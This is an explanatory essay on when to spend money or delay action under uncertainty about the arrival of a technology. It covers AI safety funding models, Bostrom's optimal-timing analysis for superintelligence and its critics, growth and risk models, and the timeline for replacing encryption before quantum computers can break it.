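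Cook and Corlouer's estimate of the starting money was out of date within weeks. They counted $32.3 billion in the effective altruism community, including $17 billion from Forbes's 6 October 2022 estimate of Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth. They published on 24 October, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November. They had assumed that roughly 15% of the total would go to AI risk and used a figure of $4 billion. Applying 15% to the $15.3 billion left without Bankman-Fried's wealth gives $2.3 billion. By their calculations, halving the starting money cuts U from 0.32 to 0.22, and a much poorer funder should spend more slowly at first.

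The collapse also undermines their growth rate. They estimated that the community's money had grown by 21% a year since 2015, but without Bankman-Fried's fortune it had grown by about 6%. In their model, slower growth lowers the best spending rate, though not to the 2022 level. The two-payment formula gives the opposite answer, because in it slower growth only makes saving less attractive. But when bunched spending is wasteful, a funder that expects to be richer later can also afford to spend more now.

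The model barely accounts for research outside the funder's control, which the authors think is its biggest weakness, especially for late arrival dates. It is a fair approximation if universities and companies do little of the work, but if they solve most of the problem themselves, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that good projects never run out and only become gradually less valuable. One reader suspected that a field spending 30% of its capital a year would run out of worthwhile projects and gain a reputation for extravagance, so the extra money might do harm.

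Another objection concerns a second version of the model, in which the field has a stock of "capacity", such as skills, trust and money. The field can let this stock grow or use it for direct work that soon loses its value. If the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses at most about 3% of capacity a year at first, and it uses the most after the most likely arrival date. A commenter asked whether this result was strange enough to refute the model.

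Waiting past the most likely arrival date can make sense because, on a lognormal curve, that date comes long before the median. On the curve fitted to Ord's forecast, it is less than four years away, and the technology has only a 14% chance of arriving by then. If capacity grows by 20% a year and the chance of arrival in a given year falls by only 5% a year, waiting another year makes the work worth 1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14 times as much, before discounting. Cook and Corlouer explain the result in the same way. They also give a warning that matters more now than in 2022: a lognormal curve assigns very little probability to the next few years, and a forecast that assigned them more would raise the initial spending rate.

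### The patient investor

The economist Philip Trammell has made the main case for saving. In his model, each year's spending does good in that year, and funders differ in how much they discount the future. A single funder does best to spend a constant share of its fund every year:

share = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

Here r is the return on investments, δ is the funder's discount rate, and γ is how quickly returns to spending diminish. If γ is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic value, the share is δ. A funder that discounts at 1% a year should then spend 1% of its fund a year, whatever its investments earn.

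Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, adds a second funder with the same goal and less patience. Even if their patience differs only slightly, the impatient funder can end up paying for everything until its money runs out, while the patient one spends nothing before that date. The patient funder thinks the early years already get too much, so its own money does more good later. The impatient funder benefits from moving first, because it can spend faster knowing that someone else will pay for the later years.

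With logarithmic value, the patient funder's wait in years is

t = ln(1 + (B_H × δ_H)/(B_L × δ_L) × e^(δ_L/δ_H − 1)) / δ_H

where H is the impatient funder and L the patient one. Suppose they have equal funds and discount at 5% and 1% (invented rates). The patient funder waits about 24 years. If it has a tenth as much money as the other, it waits 63 years. In a discussion of *The case for ignoring the world's current*, Trammell's own guess for a narrow cause with two equal funders was about fifty years.

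The possible arrival of a risky technology shortens the wait. If spending is worth nothing to either funder after the technology arrives, the hazard rate (the yearly rate of arrival, given that it hasn't arrived yet) is added to both funders' discount rates, so the difference in their patience matters less.

| Constant hazard rate | Discount rates including the hazard | Patient funder's wait |
|---|---|---|
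| 0% | 1% and 5% | 24 years |
| 2% | 3% and 7% | 12 years |
| 5% | 6% and 10% | 7.5 years |
| 20% | 21% and 25% | 2.8 years |

Waiting to spend is therefore most clearly better when the technology is unlikely to arrive soon or when money keeps its value afterwards. Investments must also grow faster than the cost of doing good. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* finds that they have done so for cash gifts to the very poor, since shares have returned about 5.2% a year over 125 years, while the incomes of the world's poorest tenth have grown by 2.6% a year over the past 35. It offers no such comparison for reducing the risk of human extinction, because nobody has measured how the cost of reducing that risk changes. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’*, the interviewers raise two other ways that waiting could fail: humanity may destroy itself before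 the trust pays out, or people may become so rich that the gift does little good.

A patient funder also needs to recognise the kind of event it has been saving for. Trammell thought COVID-19 was probably not one, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments and impatient donors were happy to pay for relief. An AI takeover would do permanent damage, so by this reasoning it is much closer to the kind of event that patient funders save for.

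A small funder may have good reason to save even if it is no more patient than anyone else. In the two-payment example, if other people's work is already worth 50 when the foundation chooses, the foundation's best first payment falls from 40 to 10. It falls to zero if their work is worth about 67. Laws that force foundations to pay out a minimum each year could therefore reduce the good they do. Trammell calculates that for a very patient funder with a tiny share of the total money, such a rule can be almost as bad as confiscating its money.

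### Spending on AI safety in 2026

Cook and Corlouer estimated that in 2022 the AI safety community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year. Spending has since risen sharply. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports commitments to technical safety, security and building the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 total alone would be a quarter of the whole fund in the 2022 model. The somewhat broader estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists eleven funders, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting.

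Forecasts of earlier arrival are one reason, and they favour faster spending in every model here. In the two-payment model, someone who gives a 70% chance of arrival within five years, as in the invented distribution used earlier, should save part of a fund only if it can grow by more than 27% a year. The panel's forecast still justifies saving a large part of the fund. Coefficient Giving says its programme director now forecasts an earlier arrival than before, but most of its work would be worth doing even if AI arrives late.

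Anthropic's stock market listing may also bring new money. The company listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares in a charitable fund. Only part of this would go to AI safety, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* adds that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, and that the shares fell below the listing price within days.

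If other donors will add money later, a funder has reason to spend its own sooner. In the two-payment example, if newcomers are certain to add 100 at the second date, the best first payment rises from 40 to 60. If they are equally likely to add 200 or nothing, it rises only to 52, although the average addition is the same. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* compares the mood before the listing with that of early 2022, just before FTX failed. Given that precedent, a foundation should plan on other donors giving less than they have pledged.

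More money also lowers the standard for grants. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, Coefficient Giving lowered its threshold for global health grants this year from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times. A similar drop in the threshold for AI safety grants would weaken the case for saving, because each saved dollar would do less good later.

Coefficient Giving has also sped up its grantmaking. It now usually needs only one approval besides the grant investigator's, and it approved an initial $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It argues that money is worth more to an organisation today than in two years, because hiring and planning take time and the field should be ready for new donors. Faster decisions and early growth both favour spending now. But staff time is now the main limit on its impact. If it can't investigate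 grants properly, the next dollar spent this year does less good, which favours spreading the money over more years.

For a smaller foundation, the rise in other people's spending has two opposite effects. In the two-payment example with a 20% chance of early arrival, its best first payment is

40 − 0.6 × (what others have already done) + 0.2 × (what others will add later)

as long as the result is between 0 and 100. The others' later money has to be more than three times their present contribution before it becomes a reason for the foundation to pay out more than 40 now.

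## When the action itself changes the arrival date

The spending schedules in the previous section take the arrival date as given, but some actions move it. A grant for safety research may also teach developers how to build more powerful AI and so bring the date forward, while a licensing law may push it back. These actions change how well prepared people are and also when the technology comes, and the foundation has to value the two effects separately:

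change in expected value = Σ p₀(t) × [V₁(t) − V₀(t)] + Σ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] × V₁(t)

Here p₀ and V₀ are the arrival probabilities and values without the action, and p₁ and V₁ are those with it. The first sum is the gain from better preparation if the dates stay the same. The second is the effect of moving the dates. V must now include the value of everything that follows from arrival at date t, not just the action's contribution, because moving the date changes all of it.

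Suppose, with invented numbers, that early and late arrival are equally likely. The outcome is worth 60 if arrival is early and 80 if it is late, because people have had longer to prepare. A grant improves preparation, which adds 4 in both cases, but it also moves 10 percentage points of probability from late to early. That shift lowers the expected value by 0.1 × (84 − 64) = 2, so the grant's net benefit is 2. If the grant moved more than 20 points, it would do more harm than good.

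### The test for a year's delay

Suppose developers could launch the technology today with a chance q of catastrophe, or in a year with a lower chance q′. A good arrival today is worth V, a catastrophe is worth nothing, and waiting a year loses a share ℓ of the value of a good arrival. Launching now is worth (1 − q) × V, and launching in a year is worth (1 − q′) × (1 − ℓ) × V. Delay is better if

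(q − q′) × V > (1 − q′) × ℓ × V

A year's delay is worthwhile if the fall in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the value at stake, exceeds the benefit lost in that year. The lost benefit counts only if the arrival goes well. If a year's work would cut the risk from 20% to 19%, and waiting would lose 0.5% of the value at stake, the gain is 1% of that value and the expected loss is about 0.4% (0.5% times the 81% chance that the arrival goes well), so the delay is worthwhile.

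People who agree about the risk can still disagree about ℓ, because it depends on whose benefits count.

### If the whole future counts

Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with each year worth the same. Delaying it by a year would lose about a billionth of the total value. Cutting *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss, by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of ten million years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this kind of argument in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*.

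However, something else might destroy humanity during the wait, which makes ℓ much larger than a billionth. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers the chance by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, it puts the combined risk from asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics at less than 0.5% a century, or 0.005% a year. On those figures, a year's delay removes about 200 times as much risk as it adds.

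The paper's best reason for speeding up AI is that a well-behaved superintelligence might help people control other new technologies, such as synthetic biology. Speeding up would be safer if these technologies added more than about one percentage point of risk a year. That threshold is a very uncertain guess, but even a tenth of it would exceed the risks in the first list.

### If only people now alive count

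Waiting does much more harm if we count only people already alive, because some of them will die before the technology can help them. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people.

If a good arrival would prevent nearly all of these deaths, ℓ is about 0.76%. With a 25% risk at the start, a year's delay must then lower the risk by about 0.57 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is more than a hundred times the reduction required by asteroids, war and the other risks in the first list, but still less than the guess of one point a year.

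The average obscures a conflict of interest between people with different chances of dying soon. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year and should accept the delay if it lowers the risk from the technology by 0.05 percentage points. Someone with a 10% chance of dying in the next year should accept it only if it lowers that risk by more than 8 points.

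### Bostrom's optimal delays

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how long to wait on this second valuation. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives the longer expected life whenever

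(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would extend the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

The more realistic choice is when to launch. In Bostrom's model, the yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Safety work lowers the risk P by a constant proportion each year, at a continuous rate λ. Waiting a little longer cuts the risk by λP, but a share m₀ of people die and miss the benefit if the launch goes well. The living also get a little more ordinary life, which adds m₁. Waiting is therefore better as long as

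λP + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − P), which is the same as P > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% of its current level each year, λ is about 0.105 and developers should launch once the risk has fallen to 19%. The main results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these delays:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
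| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never |
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
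| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

The longest finite waits come with slow but steady progress, because developers soon finish most of the useful work when progress is fast, and waiting achieves little when there is almost none. For a 95% risk and a 1% yearly cut, the paper reports a wait of 14.3 years, but its formula gives 31.4.

Several refinements to the basic model change the best delay. In the basic model, the best wait is eight months for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. Discounting later years of life by 3% a year lengthens the wait to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch at once. If, in addition, people value each extra year of life less the more years they have, the best wait is 1.1 years.

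Bostrom's death rate matters more than any of these. A rate of 1/40 a year means that 2.5% of people die in the first year, more than three times the actual 0.76%. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years, because most people die old. With a rate of 1%, which leaves some room for today's population to age, the same formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about eight and a half years. Keeping Bostrom's death rate but assuming that superintelligence extends the average remaining life to only 60 years gives a wait of almost eleven years. The short delays in the middle of the table therefore depend heavily on these assumptions, though the delays for very fast safety progress change much less.

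### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom's best-known advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a version of the model in which safety work gets easier once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that.

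At these rates, the first 1.3 years with the system cut the risk by almost half. At 5% a year, one of the rates he considers for the period before the system exists, the same cut would take nearly thirteen years. Because of this difference, if the system is five years away and the initial risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan in the model is to skip those five years, if possible, then pause for 1.3 years before launching.

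The argument depends on the assumed burst of progress, which Bostrom supports with reasons but no measurements. The case for an early pause would be much stronger if the most important safety work turned out to be slow theoretical research, or if developers could not safely study a dangerous system at all.

Bostrom also considers a developer that can test the system during the pause and launch sooner or later depending on the results. This option value improves the outcome in all eight of his scenarios, although by less than 4%. In one, the average wait rises from 1.3 to 3.2 years, and in another it falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years. Tests help only if the people in charge will act on a bad result.

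He warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A pause that comes too early might also make people unwilling to accept a later one. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to give up some of its lead, since that needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up, but he thinks any lead is now a few months at most.

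### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to starting from a calculation of expected years of life, which he argues doesn't match most people's preferences. He thinks most people would reject the very question of what risk of everyone dying they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He also cares about future generations, whom the model leaves out, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anybody builds superintelligence.

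Readers made similar points in a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a whole and was working out what follows from one part of a more plausible view. He has also written that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

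In a footnote, Bostrom allows the "risk" to mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The basic model therefore treats a 20% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of one person in five. Anyone who gives even modest weight to future generations should consider the first much worse, because it could leave nobody to have descendants. A decision-maker who cares about both present and future people should therefore set a lower bar for delay than one who considers only people now alive. How much lower depends on the weight given to future people, which mortality data can't determine.

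### When going faster is safer

Delay can also increase the danger to future generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study a world in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology, A. Some levels are dangerous because, for example, many people can make a deadly virus and nobody can yet stop it. The total risk is

total risk = ∫ (yearly risk at level A) / (speed of progress at level A) dA

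and the chance of survival is e^(−total risk). Progress takes the world through every level once, and going faster means spending less time at each. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a dangerous stage carries a 0.1% risk each year and lasts 100 years. The total risk is 0.1 and the chance of survival is about 90.5%. At twice the speed the stage lasts 50 years, and the chance rises to 95.1%.

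Stopping at a dangerous level would be the worst choice. The yearly risk would never go away, so a catastrophe would happen eventually.

This helps only if later levels are safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect that. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Under the best policy, risk can rise and then fall, as pollution sometimes does when countries develop. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough.

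In one worked example, the yearly risk today is 0.1% and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, or 0.07 points for each year gained. If AI safety work cuts the risk from AI by one percentage point a year, that reduction is a much stronger reason for delay than the 0.07-point gain is for haste.

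The result assumes that all technology speeds up together, so it doesn't apply if dangerous inventions arrive sooner but the defences against them don't. It also depends on governments responding sensibly to risk, and a severe and lasting policy failure can reverse the result. If the world never becomes safe enough, speed makes no difference to whether a catastrophe eventually happens.

The most important exception for AI is risk that comes from developing a technology instead of from living with it. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Without any policy response, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ and halves the development time, so the total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). The total halves if ζ is 0, stays the same if ζ is 1 (as when each invention carries the same risk), and doubles if ζ is 2. A good policy response widens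 the range of cases in which faster progress lowers the total risk, but faster progress can still raise it.

Bostrom's model is an extreme case of risk from development, because the danger comes all at once at launch and safety work needs time. Slowing AI while safety research and vaccine development continue is very different from slowing everything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves allow for safety measures that are well targeted and barely slow general progress.

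### Slowing the spread of a technology in order to learn

A government can also let a technology arrive but slow its adoption. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may prove dangerous, and society learns about the danger over time. Society does best to adopt the technology gradually, usually speeding up as people learn more.

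Suppose each sector gains 1 unit a year from using the technology, and there is a 10% chance that it will cause a disaster this year in every sector that uses it. A sector that would lose 5 units in a disaster should adopt now, because its expected loss of 0.5 is less than its gain. A sector that would lose 20 should wait, because its expected loss is 2. If a year of experience lowers the chance of disaster to 4%, the second sector's expected loss falls to 0.8, and it should adopt too.

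Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth from the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Firms that don't bear all the damage adopt too quickly. Gradual adoption helps when the danger grows with use, as with failures of automated systems in hospitals or power grids. It offers little protection if a single system could cause a global catastrophe from its developer's data centre.

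### What an extra year or two would have to achieve

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down, which might buy an extra year or two. Earlier in the year, Haggstrom had criticised him for an essay that insisted on pushing ahead. The test gives the fall in risk that would justify a two-year delay:

| Whose benefits count | Share lost per year of waiting | 10% initial risk | 25% | 50% |
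|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including future generations | 0.1% (other catastrophes) | 0.2 points | 0.15 points | 0.1 points |
| People now alive, at today's death rate | 0.76% | 1.4 points | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |
| People now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 4.6 points | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |

The first row uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure for today's yearly risk, although part of that risk may come from AI itself. A one-year delay would need about half as much.

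If safety work cuts the risk by one point a year, a two-year slowdown would be enough for the first two rows but not for the third. The third row overstates how many people will die in those two years, so the slowdown passes on either valuation, provided that the guess of one point a year is roughly right and the time is really spent on safety work.

The timing of the slowdown could matter more than its length. With an initial risk of 25% and the rates that Bostrom assumes, two years of progress at 5% a year, before the most capable system exists, would lower the risk by 2.4 percentage points. Two years starting when developers first have the system would lower it by about 12 points, which is enough for every row of the table. A developer that can slow down only once should therefore save most of the delay for when it first has the system, unless it expects competitors or its own investors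 to make a pause impossible by then.

A slowdown might also fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has an even chance of holding for two years and lowering the risk by 4 percentage points. Otherwise it collapses at once, and the dispute leaves less careful developers in front, which raises the risk by 2 points. The expected fall in risk is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. The two years are lost only if the slowdown holds, so with a 25% initial risk, the fall needed to justify the attempt is half the figure in the table, or about 0.6 points at today's death rate. The attempt is worthwhile, but it wouldn't be if the chance of holding fell below about 41%. In that case, a promise by each company to slow down only if its main rivals do, checked by inspectors, might be better than a longer pause that nobody could enforce.

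## A worked decision: replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

An organisation that replaces its encryption doesn't affect when quantum computers arrive, so it can take the probability distribution of arrival dates as given. But its deadline is unusual because the damage can begin years before the technology exists.

*Public-key encryption* lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. RSA, a widely used form, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very long number, 617 digits long in the common RSA-2048 version. Ordinary computers can't do this in a reasonable time. A large and reliable enough quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of particles or circuits, could do it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has announced such a machine. But a spy agency can record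 encrypted traffic today and read it once it has one, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". The agency could also use the machine to forge digital signatures, which show who issued a document or a software update.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca wanted organisations to act well before arrival. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that they should replace their encryption before large quantum computers exist, and sooner still if they need long-term secrecy. The rule that carries his name, explained in Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*, is that some data will be exposed if

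X + Y > Z

where X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years needed to replace the encryption (the lead time), and Z is the number of years until the machine arrives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that messages must stay secret for 10 years (X), replacing the old encryption takes 8 years (Y), and a quantum computer that can break it arrives in year 15 (Z). The last message under the old encryption goes out in year 8 and must stay secret until year 18. The computer's owner can read messages sent between years 5 and 8 while they still need to be secret, so X + Y − Z = 3 years of traffic are exposed.

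The inequality uses a single arrival date. If the organisation has a probability distribution over dates instead, it can calculate the exposure at each date and average the results, weighted by probability, as in the expected-value formula. The probabilities here are also invented.

| Arrival | Chance | Years of traffic exposed if replacement starts now | If it starts in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
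| In 10 years | 20% | 8 | 11 |
| In 15 years | 30% | 3 | 6 |
| In 25 years | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected exposure | | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The average arrival date is 19 years away. Someone who put that date into Mosca's inequality would conclude that starting now leaves no data exposed, because 10 + 8 is less than 19.

The delay costs 1.5 expected years of exposed traffic. A quicker way to get this figure is to take each year of traffic separately and find the chance that the machine arrives before that year's secrets expire:

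expected exposure = sum over each year s under the old encryption of P(arrival before year s + X)

The delay adds three years of traffic, and each year's traffic has a 50% chance of exposure. If waiting would save $6 million (another invented figure) because suppliers' products will be cheaper and better by then, the organisation should wait only if a year of exposed traffic would do less than $4 million of harm.

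Counting years of traffic understates the harm from delay in one way, because it treats a secret that leaks a day early the same as one that leaks ten years early. If we weight each year's traffic by the years of secrecy it loses, the three-year delay more than doubles the expected loss, from about 7.8 to 17.4, while the simple count rises by only 60%.

### Forecasts of arrival

The most recent expert survey is the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. Its 26 experts put the chance of a machine able to break public-key encryption at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. Mosca and Marco Piani wrote the report, which is dated 9 March 2026 (*Quantum Security & PQC*, 2026). The *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* disclosed that both work for evolutionQ, a company that sells quantum-safe products. Project Eleven (2026), a company with a similar commercial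 interest, gives 2033 as its baseline for the arrival of such a machine, with other scenarios at 2030 and 2042.

Mosca's own early forecast put the threat sooner than the survey does. In April 2015 he gave a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break some important public-key encryption by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. Since no such break is known, the standard update lowers the 2031 figure to (1/2 − 1/7) / (6/7), or about 42%. The surveyed experts now give roughly the same chance over a period twice as long.

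Researchers have sharply cut their estimates of how large a quantum computer would need to be to break RSA-2048. They measure size in *physical qubits*, the computer's basic units, most of which would be used to correct errors.

| Estimate | Physical qubits |
|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million |
| Gidney, May 2025 | under 1 million |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | 100,000 |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | as few as 10,000, made from single atoms |
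| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | about 23,000, or 45,000 on a less favourable assumption |

Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that the 2025 machine would need less than a week. The two estimates from early 2026 appear among the references of *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026). The last row comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), which estimates a running time of 3.14 days. *Cat qubits* are superconducting circuits that suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

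Researchers are also cutting the number of operations. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes using a language model to search automatically for more efficient circuits. Toffoli gates are the most resource-intensive operations, and the 20-million-qubit design needed about 2.7 billion of them.

The estimates in the table are for different designs under different assumptions, as Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026), a Polish news report, points out, so the thousandfold difference between them doesn't measure an improvement in hardware. The 23,000 figure depends on a cat qubit going about a hundred years between errors of the kind it is designed to suppress. The French company Alice & Bob, whose researchers led the work, has reported 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*.

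Reducing the number of qubits needed to break encryption brings the arrival date closer if the qubits don't also have to be better. If the number of usable qubits doubled every two years (an invented rate), cutting the number needed to a tenth would remove 3.3 doublings and bring the date forward by almost seven years. A design that needs fewer but much better qubits could bring it forward by far less.

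### The official deadlines

In 2022 the US government set a goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, set earlier deadlines for the most valuable and sensitive federal systems. These systems must use quantum-resistant methods to set up secret keys by the end of 2030 and to sign documents and software by the end of 2031. The remaining systems keep the 2035 date under the Office of Management and Budget's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

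The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which approves encryption methods for federal use, published its final schedule for retiring quantum-vulnerable methods in October. NIST will "deprecate" these methods after 2030, meaning that anyone still using them accepts the risk, and prohibit them after 2035, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). On 3 December, NIST announced that it would publish a faster schedule but gave no dates, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports.

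| Who | Deadline |
|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027 |
| Priority US federal systems | Keys by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| Other US federal systems | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Plans by 2028, high-priority systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
| European Union | Critical infrastructure by 2030 |
| Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft | Full replacement by 2029 |

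The company dates come from Coker's *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026), and the purchasing rule comes from the Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*.

These dates are ambitious. NIST says earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use. It published the new standards in August 2024, so the same pace would put completion between 2034 and 2044. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had not prepared adequately and that some had not identified all their vulnerable systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

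Meeting the deadline would still leave a lot of traffic exposed. Suppose an agency's data must stay secret for ten years, and it finishes replacing its encryption at the end of 2030, after four more years on the old system. If we count the survey's periods from now and spread the probability evenly between years ten and fifteen, each of those four years of traffic has about a 30% to 65% chance of exposure. The expected exposure is 1.5 to 2.3 years of traffic out of the four. Finishing a year late would add 0.5 to 0.7 years. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the Department of Energy, calls 2031 "way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*.

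The White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) is usually cited as estimating that the switch will cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion over 2025–2035. The estimate predates the faster deadlines, which may raise the cost. Postponing $7.1 billion of spending by three years would save about $0.6 billion at a 3% discount rate. With the invented dates above, that saving would justify the delay only if exposing a year of federal traffic did less than $400 million of harm.

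### What comes first and what can wait

Replacing an agency's encryption now won't protect traffic that an adversary recorded last year. That damage is a sunk cost, so the recorded traffic has to be left out of Mosca's formula. If the machine in the first example arrived in 6 years, X + Y − Z would be 12, but only traffic from the next 8 years could benefit from a decision made today. The years NIST spent choosing the new standards are also sunk, so an organisation that adopts them now pays only for its own replacement.

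Organizations should first replace the encryption on data that must stay secret longest, and can leave short-lived secrets, such as a password that expires next month, until later. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to prioritize systems whose data will probably still be sensitive in 2030. For a company, such data might include medical records or measurements of customers' faces and fingerprints, which nobody can change after a leak.

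Most signatures can be replaced later than the encryption that protects secrets, because a forger needs a quantum computer at the time of the forgery. The exposure for signatures is the replacement time minus the arrival time, without the years of secrecy. In the first example, an eight-year replacement that starts now exposes no signatures, and one that starts in three years has an expected exposure of 0.2 years. The federal deadlines also put keys a year ahead of signatures.

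Equipment that its owner can't update is an exception. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that the signature checks built into some hardware may be impossible to change after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Suppose someone buys such a device today and it lasts 15 years. If a quantum computer able to break the encryption arrives in 10, an attacker can install forged software on the device for 5 years. With the invented 20% chance, the expected exposure is one year. The buyer can avoid this cheaply by choosing the right device now, but would later have to replace the hardware.

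Many lower-risk systems can wait for their next planned upgrade, when replacing the encryption adds less cost. Some encryption doesn't need replacing. Once two computers have agreed on a key, they use *symmetric* encryption for the message itself. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST believes the stronger approved versions of this encryption will withstand quantum computers.

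Whatever the arrival date, an organisation first has to find out where it uses vulnerable encryption. This inventory costs little compared with the full replacement, and it shortens the replacement time, Y, if forecasts suddenly move closer. The federal plan starts with the inventory in 2026–2027, then moves to trials and early replacements in 2027–2028.

### The case for waiting

Sceptics can fairly say that the machine is a long way off. The largest array of qubits so far, at the California Institute of Technology, holds 6,100 atoms in place with lasers, but it isn't a computer that could run Shor's algorithm. Even if someone builds one, at 3.14 days per key it could break only about 116 RSA keys a year. Its owner would have to choose targets, and most recorded traffic would stay unread for some time.

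Money spent on replacing encryption also can't be used to fix mistakes in how people have built their systems. A security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says attackers rarely attack the mathematics, even when it's bad, because they find those mistakes easier to exploit.

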